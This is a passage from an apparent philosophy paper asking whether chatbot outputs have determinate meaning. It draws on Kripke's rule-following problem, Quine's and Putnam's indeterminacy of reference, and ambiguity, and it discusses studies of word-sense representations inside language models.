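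The proposed remedy has a similar limitation. Barman and colleagues suggest, though not as a finished solution, that abstraction and recursion (applying a procedure repeatedly to its own results) allow finite experience to support general rules. But the sceptic can ask what makes the minus signs in (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d* stand for subtraction rather than a function that gives different results when a number has 14 digits. Any test of abstraction also uses finitely many problems.

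None of these results shows whether "+" in a model's output means addition. When the researchers marked a wrong sum as an error, they could have been checking only whether the digits were the ones they wanted, much as an inspector rejects a bolt of the wrong length. If they were instead calling the output a false statement about addition, they were assuming that "+" means addition, because a string that isn't about addition can't be a false statement about it.

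### Whose corrections count

Barman and colleagues consider the answer that a community's practice of correction determines which sums are right. They reply that other people continually hold a speaker to a rule, whereas a model in a test is checked only against a fixed record of past judgements. They add that the practice determines which answers are correct, but not what ability produces them. This seems right, and it gives another reason to separate the meaning of a model's "plus" from the model's grasp of the rule.

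In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) holds that a model can give correct sums without following the rule of addition. On this account, following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can challenge what a speaker says and hold the speaker responsible for it. In conversations with chatbots, only the people enforce standards and bear responsibility. Greater capability would not change this, because a place in a practice depends on social standing, not skill. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a place.

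Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, is more generous to models. He thinks they are already responsive to norms, meaning that they adjust to correction in ways that keep a conversation working, but that they do not own those norms, which would involve treating their claims as commitments. A chatbot that outputs 115 for 68 + 57 may well change its answer when a user writes "No, it's 125." This is good evidence of responsiveness only if the chatbot would not change its answer just as readily for a user who insists on 126. If it accepts both corrections, it is responding to disagreement and not to the norm for addition.

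It is also unclear whether some models meet Kripke's condition about procedure. When a pupil gets a long sum wrong, her teacher can usually recognise the mistake. Qwen3-32B gave a right answer after writing wrong steps, which is stranger and might make people hesitate to say that it means addition. But the condition concerns whether a *speaker* means addition, and a string can be about addition even if it has no speaker who meets the condition.

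Suppose a shop's till rings up two items at £68 and £57 and prints "Total: £5". The receipt is wrong because the shop and its customers use "total" to mean the sum, whether or not the till can respond to criticism. Leighton makes a similar point about inscriptions, maps and diagrams, which have content because people use them, correct them and draw inferences from them. A model's use of "plus" can likewise be right or wrong by a standard that people set, even if nobody can hold the model itself to account.

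This standard can't depend on what each reader does with an output. Fenoglio says that an output's practical standing depends entirely on human uptake. If its content did too, a receipt that the customer threw away unread would be neither right nor wrong. More plausibly, the general practice of using receipts supplies the standard, and the printed word is subject to that standard because of how the shop acquired and uses the till. A chatbot's "plus" must have some comparable link to English practice, such as being inherited from people who used the word for addition.

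### A problem for people as well

The sceptic's argument applies to human speakers as much as to machines. Boghossian observes that it relies only on features of content, not of whatever has the content, so it threatens thoughts as well as words. If nothing settles whether Octavia meant addition by "plus", nothing settles whether she intended to add, or believed that 68 and 57 make 125.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the argument against chatbots alone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that outputs lack content because no intention selects it, but the sceptic will ask what makes an intention to add different from an intention to quadd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hattiangadi has argued elsewhere that it is incoherent to deny that there are facts about meaning. An intentionalist who agrees needs an answer to the sceptic that works for people, and a reason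 why that answer doesn't also give content to a chatbot's words.

Whether the intentionalist can find one depends on how the sceptic is answered. If dispositions give people's words their meaning, it matters that networks have dispositions too, though much less reliable ones for long sums. If a community's practice gives words their meaning, that practice may cover a model's words as it covers the words on a receipt. The intentionalist does best if facts about meaning are primitive, because she can say that such facts are true only of minds. But then the people who wrote "plus" in the training text did mean addition by it, and she still has to show that a chatbot cannot pass their meaning on. If the sceptic cannot be answered, "68 + 57 = 125" has no determinate content, whether a chatbot outputs it or a mathematics teacher writes it on the board.

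## Indeterminacy of reference: whether many interpretations fit equally well

Kripke's sceptic asks what settles how "plus" applies to numbers that nobody has added before. W. V. O. Quine had raised a different doubt, arguing that even a complete record of which sentences people would accept in each possible situation would leave open what their words refer to. If a chatbot's word "Madrid" inherits its reference from people who wrote about Spain, it may inherit this indeterminacy too.

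### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine describes a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated before. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai." The linguist will probably write down "rabbit", but *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* lists several other possibilities, including "Hand me my bow and arrows." She can reject that one if the speaker is already holding his bow. "Rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life, and "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still on the animal, are much harder to reject. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are a rabbit stage and an undetached rabbit part, and anyone who points at one points at all three.

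The linguist could point at the ears, then at the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But first she has to find the speaker's word for "same". The word she chooses might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", and then he would say yes even if "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts. Quine held that how she translates this word depends on how she translates articles, plurals and similar devices, and that speakers' dispositions don't settle those translations either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he concluded that there was no fact about what "gavagai" refers to for her to find out.

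Some critics doubt that strange translations, such as "undetached rabbit part" for "gavagai", fit everything speakers say. Suppose a speaker sees a brown rabbit with a white tail and denies that there is a white gavagai there. If "gavagai" applied to undetached parts, he should have said there was one, because the tail is white. Quine's defender can answer that the word for "white" means "part of a white animal", but then she has to explain why people also use it for snow. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) mentions counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, and a repair by Crispin Wright.

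### Shuffling four objects

Quine later found a way to reinterpret a whole language at once, which avoids the need for such repairs. In *Ontological Relativity* (1968), he used proxy functions, which assign each object another object as its proxy. Each name then refers to the proxy of its usual bearer, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the things it usually applies to. For instance, the proxy of each thing could be the whole universe apart from that thing. "Harry" would then refer to everything except Harry, and "is tall" would apply to anything that consists of the whole universe minus one tall thing. "Harry is tall" would still be true if and only if Harry was tall. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument.

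In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam used a similar argument in which the proxies are a permutation of the original objects, that is, the same objects in a different order. Suppose there are only four objects, and the proxy of Madrid is Paris, the proxy of Paris is Spain, the proxy of Spain is France, and the proxy of France is Madrid.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
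|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | Madrid | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Spain |
| "Spain" | Spain | France |
| "France" | France | Madrid |
| "is the capital of" | Holds between Madrid and Spain, and between Paris and France | Holds between Paris and France, and between Spain and Madrid |

The last row replaces both members of each pair with their proxies. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is now about Paris and France, and "Paris is the capital of France" is about Spain and Madrid. Both are among the new pairs, so both sentences are still true. "Madrid is the capital of France" is about Paris and Madrid, which are not a pair, so it is still false. These names and this predicate form sixteen simple sentences. The same two are true and the same fourteen are false on either interpretation, although every name now has a different referent.

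The same reasoning works for any number of objects. Let π(*x*) be the proxy of *x*. The shuffled relation holds between π(*x*) and π(*y*) if and only if *x* is the capital of *y*, so replacing the names' referents with their proxies never changes the truth value of a simple sentence. Sentences built from simple ones with "not", "and" or "or" therefore keep their truth values too. So does "Something is the capital of Spain", because each object is the proxy of exactly one object.

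The new referents can even be a different sort of thing from the originals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives an example with three sprinters. If "Bolt", "Gatlin" and "Powell" refer to the numbers 3, 4 and 5, and "is Jamaican" applies to odd numbers, then "Bolt is Jamaican" and "Powell is Jamaican" are still true, and "Gatlin is Jamaican" is still false.

Putnam extended the argument from the actual world to other possible situations. In his example, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains that his definitions also cover every other possible situation, and ensure that "A cat is on a mat" keeps its original truth value in each. The four-object example works in the same way. Suppose Spain had made Barcelona its capital, and let Barcelona be its own proxy.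 On the shuffled interpretation, "is the capital of" would then hold between Barcelona and France, and between Spain and Madrid. It would no longer hold between Paris and France, so "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would be false, just as it would be on the ordinary interpretation.

### Reference and truth

The permutation challenges determinate reference much more than determinate truth. It gives someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain no reason to doubt that she can get a true answer. If content is just truth conditions, the Madrid string even has the same content under the ordinary and shuffled interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat propositions as sets of possible worlds, though they add that their argument doesn't depend on this. On that definition, the permutation doesn't help them show that an output fails to express a unique proposition. Other philosophers think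 that a proposition contains the things it is about. On their view, the shuffled interpretation does change the content, because it replaces Madrid with Paris.

Quine's claim about translating whole sentences is stronger. He held that two translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still translate countless sentences incompatibly, because differences in some translations would make up for differences in others. If so, a sentence could be true according to one manual and false according to the other, with nothing to decide between them, which would threaten determinate truth. However, while anyone can apply the permutation to any language, there is no comparable recipe for producing two complete manuals of this kind. In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom argues that indeterminacy is in one sense a matter of degree, and he thinks the degree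 is probably not very high.

Putnam also had an argument that threatens truth more directly. Suppose the only requirement on an interpretation is that it make what people say true, and a badly trained chatbot keeps producing "Madrid is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Spain". If we let "Madrid" refer to Paris and "Paris" to Madrid, and leave the other words alone, both outputs are true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that a similar reinterpretation can make almost any consistent set of sentences true, as long as the world contains enough things. It would then be nearly impossible for a consistent speaker or chatbot to be wrong.

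Putnam did not think reference was really so indeterminate. As PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* explains, he regarded this indeterminacy as an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that passes every test might be false. He eventually gave up the argument. In 2015 he wrote that "Realism and Reason", the paper in which he had attacked realism this way, "was wrong", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

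### Causes and "just more theory"

Lewis found Putnam's conclusion incredible and inferred that something besides the truth of what people say must constrain reference. Causal history is an obvious candidate. People's uses of "Madrid" mostly trace back to Madrid, not Paris, so a causal constraint would rule out the shuffled interpretation.

Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. If we add the sentence "A name refers to whatever causes its use in the right way" to everything else we accept, we can reinterpret "causes" along with all the other words, so that it stands for a relation between uses of "Madrid" and Paris. The new sentence will then be true on the shuffled interpretation too.

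Lewis answered that reference itself must fit the actual causal relations, whatever anyone means by "causes". The constraint is not that a sentence about causation must be true. A builder might make the sentence "My tower is under ten metres tall" true by giving "metre" a new meaning, but that would not make his tower any shorter. Lewis admitted that a sceptic can keep asking what gives the words of this answer their reference, and that nobody can win an argument under those rules, but he thought the answer might still be correct.

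The philosopher Michael Resnik supported Lewis with a result from logic. Putnam's reply assumes that every condition on interpretations has a corresponding sentence in the theory. But a consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so no sentence in it corresponds to the condition that an interpretation must make the theory true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers seem to side with Lewis and Resnik, but leaves open whether more recent versions of Putnam's argument, by Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button, can overcome their objections.

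Even if Lewis is right about this, causation doesn't solve the problem of "gavagai". Any causal chain that leads back to a rabbit also leads back to the rabbit's parts and stages, just as a chain from "water" to H₂O also leads back to oxygen.

### Natural boundaries

Lewis preferred a constraint he took from the philosopher G. H. Merrill. Things and classes are better candidates for reference when their boundaries reflect real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis's example of a poor candidate is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. One can refer to it, as he does, but an interpretation that assigned such objects to ordinary words would be bad. The correct interpretations strike the best balance between choosing natural referents and making what people say true.

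In the example with four objects, the names alone don't favour either interpretation, because Paris is just as natural an object as Madrid. The difference is in "is the capital of". On the ordinary interpretation, it relates a city to a country if the country's government is in that city. On the shuffled interpretation, it expresses a much less natural relation, which relates Paris to France because of where the *Spanish* government is, and Spain to Madrid because of where the *French* government is.

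Another permutation swaps Madrid with Paris and Spain with France. This changes the referent of every name, but "is the capital of" still holds between exactly the same pairs. In a language with only these five expressions, naturalness could not rule it out. But English has many more, and people also say that France borders Belgium. After the swap, "France" would refer to Spain, so "borders" would need an unnatural meaning to keep that sentence true. Naturalness can therefore rule out more permutations when the vocabulary is larger.

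Naturalness does less to settle Quine's original example. In a footnote, Lewis concedes that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He was trying to avoid radical indeterminacy, on which "rabbit" could just as well refer to cherries, and did not think realists should expect perfect determinacy.

### Taking one's own language at face value

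Quine thought it makes sense to ask what a word refers to only relative to a background language. In practice, he thought, we stop asking when we reach our own language and take its words at face value, as when English speakers say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits and "Madrid" refers to Madrid. He did not look for any further fact that would settle reference.

A user who reads a chatbot's answer in English doesn't consult a translation manual, since she treats "Madrid" as a word of her own language. Quine would say that she treats her neighbours' words in the same way. She matches their "Madrid" with hers because this works well, although a translation that shuffled what the words refer to would fit what they say too. Taking words at face value seems just as reasonable for a chatbot as for a neighbour, but it cannot show that the chatbot's words have content, because a passer-by could also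 take at face value an ants' trail that happened to spell a word.

### Relations among words

A model trained only on text receives a great deal of information about how words relate to one another. According to conceptual role theories, a word's meaning depends on the role its associated concept plays in a person's reasoning or in guiding her actions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) used such a theory to argue that at least some language model outputs are meaningful. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, models can recover information about meaning from the relations among tokens, without independent access to the things people use the words to talk about.

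The theory is most plausible for logical words, such as "and". From "Madrid is in Spain" and "Paris is in France", we can infer "Madrid is in Spain and Paris is in France", and from that sentence we can infer either part. Perhaps using "and" with its English meaning is just being disposed to follow these rules. If a model also follows them, its "and" would have the same meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that following the pattern is not enough for "and" to express conjunction, because an electronic component called an AND-gate follows the same pattern. Its output voltage is high if both input voltages are, and low otherwise. The gate might be part of a system that represents something, or just part of an electrical panel. They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if the strings on either side of it express propositions, and they deny that a language model's strings do.

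One can take their example further by changing what the voltages stand for:

| Inputs | Output | If high voltage stands for "true" | If high voltage stands for "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | True, true: true | False, false: false |
| High, low | Low | True, false: false | False, true: true |
| Low, high | Low | False, true: false | True, false: true |
| Low, low | Low | False, false: false | True, true: true |

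The third column is the truth table for "and", and the fourth is the one for "or", so the same component can stand for either word. This is another permutation, but of truth and falsity instead of cities and countries. With "and", something outside the pattern does distinguish the two readings, since people generally use sentences to say what they take to be true.

The AND-gate example is a good objection to the claim that a pattern alone is enough to give "and" its meaning. But it doesn't independently support the conclusion that outputs are meaningless, because the last step of the argument depends on the assumption that the strings on either side of "and" express no propositions. If those strings inherit their content from the people who wrote the training text, the "and" between them can mean conjunction.

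### Matching structures

Søgaard makes a stronger claim than Piantadosi and Hill. He holds that language models have referential as well as inferential meaning, grounded in both internal and external causes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe his evidence from an earlier paper (2022), where he observed that the arrangement of a model's vectors is "near isomorphic" across languages, and to perceptual and physical spaces. Two arrangements are isomorphic if one can pair their members so that all the relevant relations match. For example, if the vectors for English and French words had the same arrangement, one might work out without a dictionary that "dog" goes with "chien".

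For example, Lisbon is about 500 kilometres from Madrid, Madrid is about 1,050 from Paris, and Lisbon is about 1,450 from Paris. Suppose a model has three vectors, A, B and C, and the distance from A to B is 5, from B to C 10.5, and from A to C 14.5. Of the six ways to pair the vectors with the cities, only one matches all the distances: A with Lisbon, B with Madrid and C with Paris. If we already know that the vectors stand for these cities and that distances between vectors stand for distances on the map, we can use the distances to work out which vector stands for which city.

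But we can't learn either of those things from the structure. The same numbers would fit three shops in a town that are 50, 105 and 145 metres apart. They would also fit any other pairing of the vectors with the cities, if we defined an artificial relation to match and let the distances between vectors stand for it. Lewis notes that M. H. A. Newman anticipated Putnam's argument in a 1928 paper on Bertrand Russell. If any relation will do, then when we say that some things have a certain structure, we say almost nothing about them except how many there are.

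The cities of Twin Earth would match the vectors as well as ours do, even though naturalness excludes the artificial relations and nobody would expect to find shops arranged to match thousands of vectors. The vectors are connected to our cities because people measured the distances between those cities or travelled between them, and what they wrote affected the model's training. Structural similarity is good evidence that information about the world has reached the model through text, but it cannot replace the causal history through which the information got there. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) reports that Søgaard still considers pointing at things a crucial factor in understanding language, so he seems to allow that text leaves something out.

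*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) combines structure with history in a different way. Rhee objects to the idea that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. Nobody can inspect another person's mind to find such a link. We conclude that someone is referring to Paris from her ability to describe it, distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and continue a conversation about it. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and dispositions a referential profile. People form profiles partly through perception and memory. Rhee thinks models may acquire a derivative version, because training turns the traces that these profiles leave in language into stable numerical patterns.

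Profiles help to explain how a model selects among the uses of a name. It needs one profile of "Paris" after "The Louvre is located in" and another for a question about Paris, Texas. But profiles can't rule out the permuted interpretation. A model that distinguishes the French Paris from the Texan one will produce the same sentences and accept the same corrections on that interpretation, where each "Paris" has a different referent. Rhee doesn't claim that profiles can rule it out, and relies instead on a causal chain that runs from the world through human practice and language to the model's parameters. Rhee also reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière consider relations among words insufficient for reference, and require a system to have a function that concerns the world.

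### Whether the problem is worse for models

The permutation applies to people as much as to chatbots. Being able to see Madrid, or point at it while saying its name, doesn't by itself exempt people, because Putnam's argument lets us reinterpret "see" and "point" as well. Perception helps only if Lewis was right that reference must fit actual causal relations and not just sentences about them. If he was, a chatbot's "Madrid" also has a causal connection to the city, although it runs through other people's writing. Training a model on photographs of Madrid gives it a shorter connection of the same general kind.

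Lewis's naturalness constraint carries over to models even more easily, since it concerns the things referred to and not the speaker. "Is the capital of" has the same natural and unnatural candidate referents whoever uses it. An intentionalist could object that naturalness constrains what people think, and affects their words only through their thoughts. Lewis was sympathetic to starting with thoughts, but he said this would probably just move the problem from words to thoughts. Even on the intentionalist's view, the people who wrote the training text would have determinate words for a model to inherit.

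Rabbit parts may be a harder case for models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments suggesting that four-month-old infants represent a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever is in front of it. In another, newly hatched chicks became attached to an object whose middle they couldn't see. The next day they approached a version with its ends connected rather than one with a gap. Perhaps people's "rabbit" refers to whole rabbits partly because human perception tracks whole objects from an early age. A Quinean could reply that the infants might be tracking parts that belong together. But if perception does favour whole rabbits, a model trained only on text has no such perception of its own and must get this part of the word's meaning from the people who wrote about rabbits.

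Someone who holds that language models borrow reference from human writers can accept that "rabbit" is slightly indeterminate between rabbits and their temporal stages, since the chatbot's word would be indeterminate only because the writers' word already was. A defender of model reference who relies only on relations among words cannot appeal to the writers, and is left with every interpretation that preserves those relations.

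## Ambiguous words and sentences with no speaker to ask

Ordinary ambiguity often affects whether a sentence is true, whereas it hardly ever matters to the truth of a sentence whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their temporal stages. Suppose a chatbot outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" and the object is a cricket bat. The sentence is true if "bat" means the sports equipment and false if it means the animal. Both meanings are standard English, so even if a chatbot's words get their meanings from English speakers, that does not settle which meaning "bat" has here.

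Hattiangadi and Schoubye give examples of three kinds of ambiguity:

- "A bat is stuck in the window" is lexically ambiguous. English has one word for a flying mammal and another for a piece of sports equipment, and they look and sound the same by coincidence. Both are count nouns, so grammar doesn't tell them apart.
- "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" is structurally ambiguous. "With the briefcase" can go with "hit", in which case Frank used it as a weapon, or with "the boy", in which case the boy had it.
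- "There is something in the boot" depends on dialect, since "boot" can mean the back of a car in Britain but not in Canada.

When a person says an ambiguous sentence, a listener can ask which reading she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this question has no answer when a model outputs the sentence, because only an intention could determine the reading.

### Sita's bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main evidence is a story about a woman called Sita. She sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a sports bat, as everyone else can see, so her listeners assume she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, the most natural interpretation in the circumstances doesn't determine what her words mean. They conclude that her intention does, at least in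 part.

The judgement is plausible, though they report no survey, and "what Sita said" might concern what she meant rather than what her words meant. The judgement could also be explained by either her intention or the process that produced her words. On Stojnić's account, Sita's thought of an animal activated the entry for the animal word in her mental lexicon, and that is enough to make her sentence false. A slip of the tongue would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose Sita takes the object for a bird and tries to say "bird", but the entry for the flying mammal is selected instead. She didn't intend to use either word spelled "bat", yet she still seems to have said, falsely, that a flying mammal is stuck in the window.

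In another version, Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the earlier speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in her report, even if she doesn't know what she is reporting. They think such uses are rare. A chatbot might be in a similar position when it repeats a sentence from a web page, although they would reply that a chatbot, unlike Sita, cannot defer to the earlier speaker. Most outputs, however, have no single earlier speaker whose intention could determine which meaning is correct.

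Sita might also be unsure which kind of bat she is looking at. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it would then be very strange for her to flatly assert that a bat is stuck in the window. They infer that a speaker who isn't deferring must have one meaning in mind. But the strangeness may show only that careful speakers avoid a sentence when they can't choose between its readings, so it doesn't follow that the sentence would mean nothing if she said it.

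### Intention, process and surrounding text

If a chatbot has no intentions, the process that produced its words might determine the correct reading of an ambiguous word or sentence. Stone and Stojnić hold that this process already determines which English words the chatbot produced. The surrounding text might also determine the reading, if the correct reading is the one a competent reader would choose given that text.

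The natural reading of an output can depend on the question it answers. Suppose a chatbot outputs "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase". A competent reader will think that Frank used the briefcase if the user asked what Frank used as a weapon, but that the boy had it if the user asked which boy Frank hit. The table compares what each candidate implies, assuming that the chatbot has no intentions.

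| Sentence and circumstances | Intention | Process | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sita mistakes a sports bat for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window" | Animal | Animal | Sports bat, if what her listeners can see counts |
| A chatbot, asked what broke the glass, outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" | No reading | Sports bat, if a learned pattern for the sports word produced it | Sports bat |
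| A chatbot, asked which boy Frank hit, outputs "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" | No reading | The boy had it, if the network represented that structure | The boy had it |
| A user in Leeds says that her car rattles, and a chatbot outputs "There is something in the boot" | No reading | Storage space, if patterns from British text produced the word | Storage space, for a British reader |

The last example raises a problem for relying on the surrounding text, because a competent reader must be competent in a particular dialect. If each user's own dialect counted, the same conversation could have different content in Leeds and Toronto. It seems better to go by the dialect of the conversation. If the user has written "tyre" and "petrol", a Canadian who reads the exchange later should interpret "boot" in its British sense.

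The process and the surrounding text usually favour the same reading, because the network computes its output from that text. Sita's listeners could not see her thoughts, whereas everything specific to a conversation that affects a chatbot is in its input, though users may not see all of it. A cricket shop's chatbot might have hidden instructions that describe the shop, and a customer who didn't know about them could misread a sentence about bats.

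### One vector at first, many afterwards

Older systems such as word2vec (2013) gave each word a single fixed vector. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the vector for "bank" therefore had to be an odd blend of finance and geography. A transformer also starts with one vector for each token, but it revises that vector in each layer.

Much of this revision happens through attention. For each position in the text, the network calculates how relevant the other available positions are and mixes information from the most relevant ones into that position's vector. "Tennis" may strongly affect the vector for "racket" in "She restrung her tennis racket", as may "heard" and "awful" in "The neighbours heard an awful racket". Training on the words people use near each kind of racket gradually produces two groups of vectors, as Stone and Stojnić describe. The network can use a vector's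 group to predict what comes next.

The networks behind chatbots generally pass information only from earlier words to later ones, so in "The racket woke the neighbours", the vector for "racket" can't depend on "woke". If nothing earlier in the text favours either the noise sense or the sports sense, that vector won't favour one, though the vectors for later words may reflect the noise sense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that "bat" always has the same vector is true only of the input layer. They cite *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020), which says that a word like "bank" has a single vector at the input. But Lake and Murphy add that the vectors in later layers should reflect the sense that fits the context, and they present tests in which this happens.

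The claim is still partly right. A network given exactly the same input in two conversations will compute the same vectors in both. Sita can say "A bat is stuck in the window" on two occasions with different animals or objects in mind, but a network has no such private difference, so it can distinguish readings only where the input differs.

### Word senses inside networks

Lake and Murphy tested older language models. They measured how similar BERT's final vector for "bank" was to its vectors for other words, where a score of 1 would mean that two vectors pointed in exactly the same direction. In "She swims toward the bank", the vector scored 0.74 for similarity to "shore" and 0.51 for similarity to "ATM". In "She deposits it at the bank", the scores were 0.51 and 0.66. GPT-2, which generates text, gave similar results for "bank", but its vector for "lead" stayed closer to words for an advantage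 than to words for metal, even in "She lifted the lead."

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, examined three generative models: GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They compared the vectors for a word in two sentences that called for different senses. The vectors became most distinct in the middle layers and then partly converged. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42. Meanwhile, the models' predictions about the next token kept diverging. Scott and colleagues conclude that the distinction between senses survives in the late layers in a form that similarity measures don't capture well. The result was the same for unrelated senses, as with "bank", and for related ones, as with the two kinds of "mouse".

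They also replaced a word's vector in one sentence with the same word's vector from the paired sentence, then let the network finish its calculation. When they did this in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most probable next tokens matched those for the sentence that the vector came from. But the network calculates its prediction directly from the last vector at that position, so swapping vectors near the end is almost the same as swapping the predictions. Swaps in the middle layers provide better evidence, since the network still has many steps left. For unrelated senses, between 66% and 79% of the top ten tokens matched after those swaps.

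It is unclear how some of the test pairs could contribute to the result. In "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the words up to and including "pen" are identical, so networks of this type should produce identical vectors for "pen". Other pairs put the clue before the ambiguous word, such as "The car trunk holds luggage" and "The tree trunk grows tall".

Evidence about structural ambiguity is harder to find. Scott and colleagues did not test it and leave open whether their findings extend to it. Evidence about "bank" doesn't show that a network represents whether "with the briefcase" modifies "hit" or "the boy", though it may well do so.

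Other researchers have tested models' outputs rather than their vectors. *Inspicio* (2026), a paper on word senses in historical languages, describes an evaluation by Meconi and colleagues (2025) in which models had to identify the sense of a word in a sentence. The best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, nearly matched specialised programs but did worse than expert human annotators. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports that Roberto Navigli (2026) finds persistent failures on rare senses.

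### Selecting a sense or predicting its neighbours

A network that has separate vectors for the two kinds of racket may only be predicting which words are likely to appear nearby. Scott and colleagues can't exclude this, because they kept only pairs of sentences for which the model's next-token predictions already differed. They did show that changes in word order could not explain the distances between vectors, since sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" had vectors that were much closer together. But the two sentences about a bank also contain different words, and that alone could explain the distance between their vectors. To rule this out, they would have needed to compare two unrelated sentences that both use "bank" in its financial sense.

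Predicting neighbouring words may be enough for Stone and Stojnić's purposes. A network can produce the sports word "racket" without grasping what a racket is, but it needs a state that connects this occurrence with past uses of that word and not of the other "racket". People who wrote "racket" near "tennis" were nearly always using the sports word, so a pattern the network learned from those neighbours comes mostly from uses of the right word. Lake and Murphy caution that a vector that shifts towards the right meaning may still not represent that meaning in detail. For lead, the details would include being heavy, being poisonous to eat and blocking radiation. Their caution matters more for whether a network understands "lead" than for which word it has produced.

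Timing is a greater difficulty, because Scott and colleagues examined the vector for a word that was already in the text, whereas the network chooses a word before it computes that word's vector. Suppose the text so far is "Stuck in the window was a", and the network gives "bat" a probability of 2%. Even if researchers could trace 1.2 percentage points of this to patterns from text about animals and 0.8 to patterns from text about sport, the program would still make a single draw with a 2% chance of "bat", and nothing in that draw would determine whether the word meant the animal or the piece of equipment.

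The next few words may settle what "bat" means. If the output continues "flapping its wings", it means the animal, and if it continues "with a broken handle", it means the sports equipment. A defender of the process account should therefore consider how the program produced the whole sentence, not only the moment it drew "bat". This makes the account less like Stojnić's theory of human speech, in which the speaker selects an entry before saying the word.

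### A pun, a bare sentence and two conflicts

Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the chatbot outputs "Why are tennis clubs so noisy? Because everyone there raises a racket." A comedian who told this joke would intend her audience to notice both senses. Stone and Stojnić hold that a single occurrence of a name cannot have two meanings at once, which is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both the emperor and an aardvark named Napoleon. They could say that the joke contains one word spelled "racket" and reminds people of the other. But the process that produced the output may not determine which word it contains, since the network could have activated the patterns for both. The surrounding text explains the pun best, because it makes both senses relevant, and a reader who noticed only one would have missed the joke. The pun's content is therefore not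 indeterminate in the way that would trouble someone who wanted a straight answer.

A sentence is harder to interpret when the context doesn't help. If a user asks for an example of a sentence containing "window", and the chatbot outputs "A bat is stuck in the window", a competent reader has no reason to think "bat" means the animal rather than the baseball bat, or the reverse. The network's representation of the word might still be closer to one meaning. When Lake and Murphy gave BERT the neutral sentence "She has the lead", its vector for "lead" scored 0.55 and 0.59 for similarity to "advantage" and "win", and 0.54 for both "iron" and "metal". It would be strange if so small a difference made the sentence about a race. In such cases, Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem right that nothing determines which reading is correct. But the output's vocabulary and grammar still limit it to a few readings.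 If the user treats it as a claim about her own window and nothing is stuck there, it is false on both readings.

The state that produced a sentence may also conflict with the sentence's natural reading. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of her window to a chatbot that generates hidden reasoning before it answers. The reasoning includes "The dark shape is a small flying mammal", and the answer is "A bat is stuck in the window." The user can see that the object is a cricket bat, so she takes the answer to be true. If she later read the reasoning, she would probably say that the answer was wrong and had only looked right. People are supposed to make the same judgement about Sita, and the user can make it without deciding whether the chatbot intended anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that the reasoning is also generated text and has no meaning of its own. But anyone who accepts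 that generated text can have content has good reason to prefer the animal reading, since the chatbot generated the answer from text that included the reasoning.

A model's internal state might also conflict with the reader's interpretation without the text showing it. If GPT-2 had generated "She lifted the lead", its vector for "lead" would suggest an advantage, whereas most readers would think of metal. But Lake and Murphy measured similarity in the top layer, and Scott and colleagues' results suggest that late-layer similarity can fail to show distinctions that the model uses. The continuation would be better evidence. If it were "by six points", the text would also support the advantage reading, whereas "and dropped it on her foot" would mean that the supposed state had little influence on what followed, leaving no good reason to prefer it to the reader's interpretation.

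### Why detecting ambiguity is not enough

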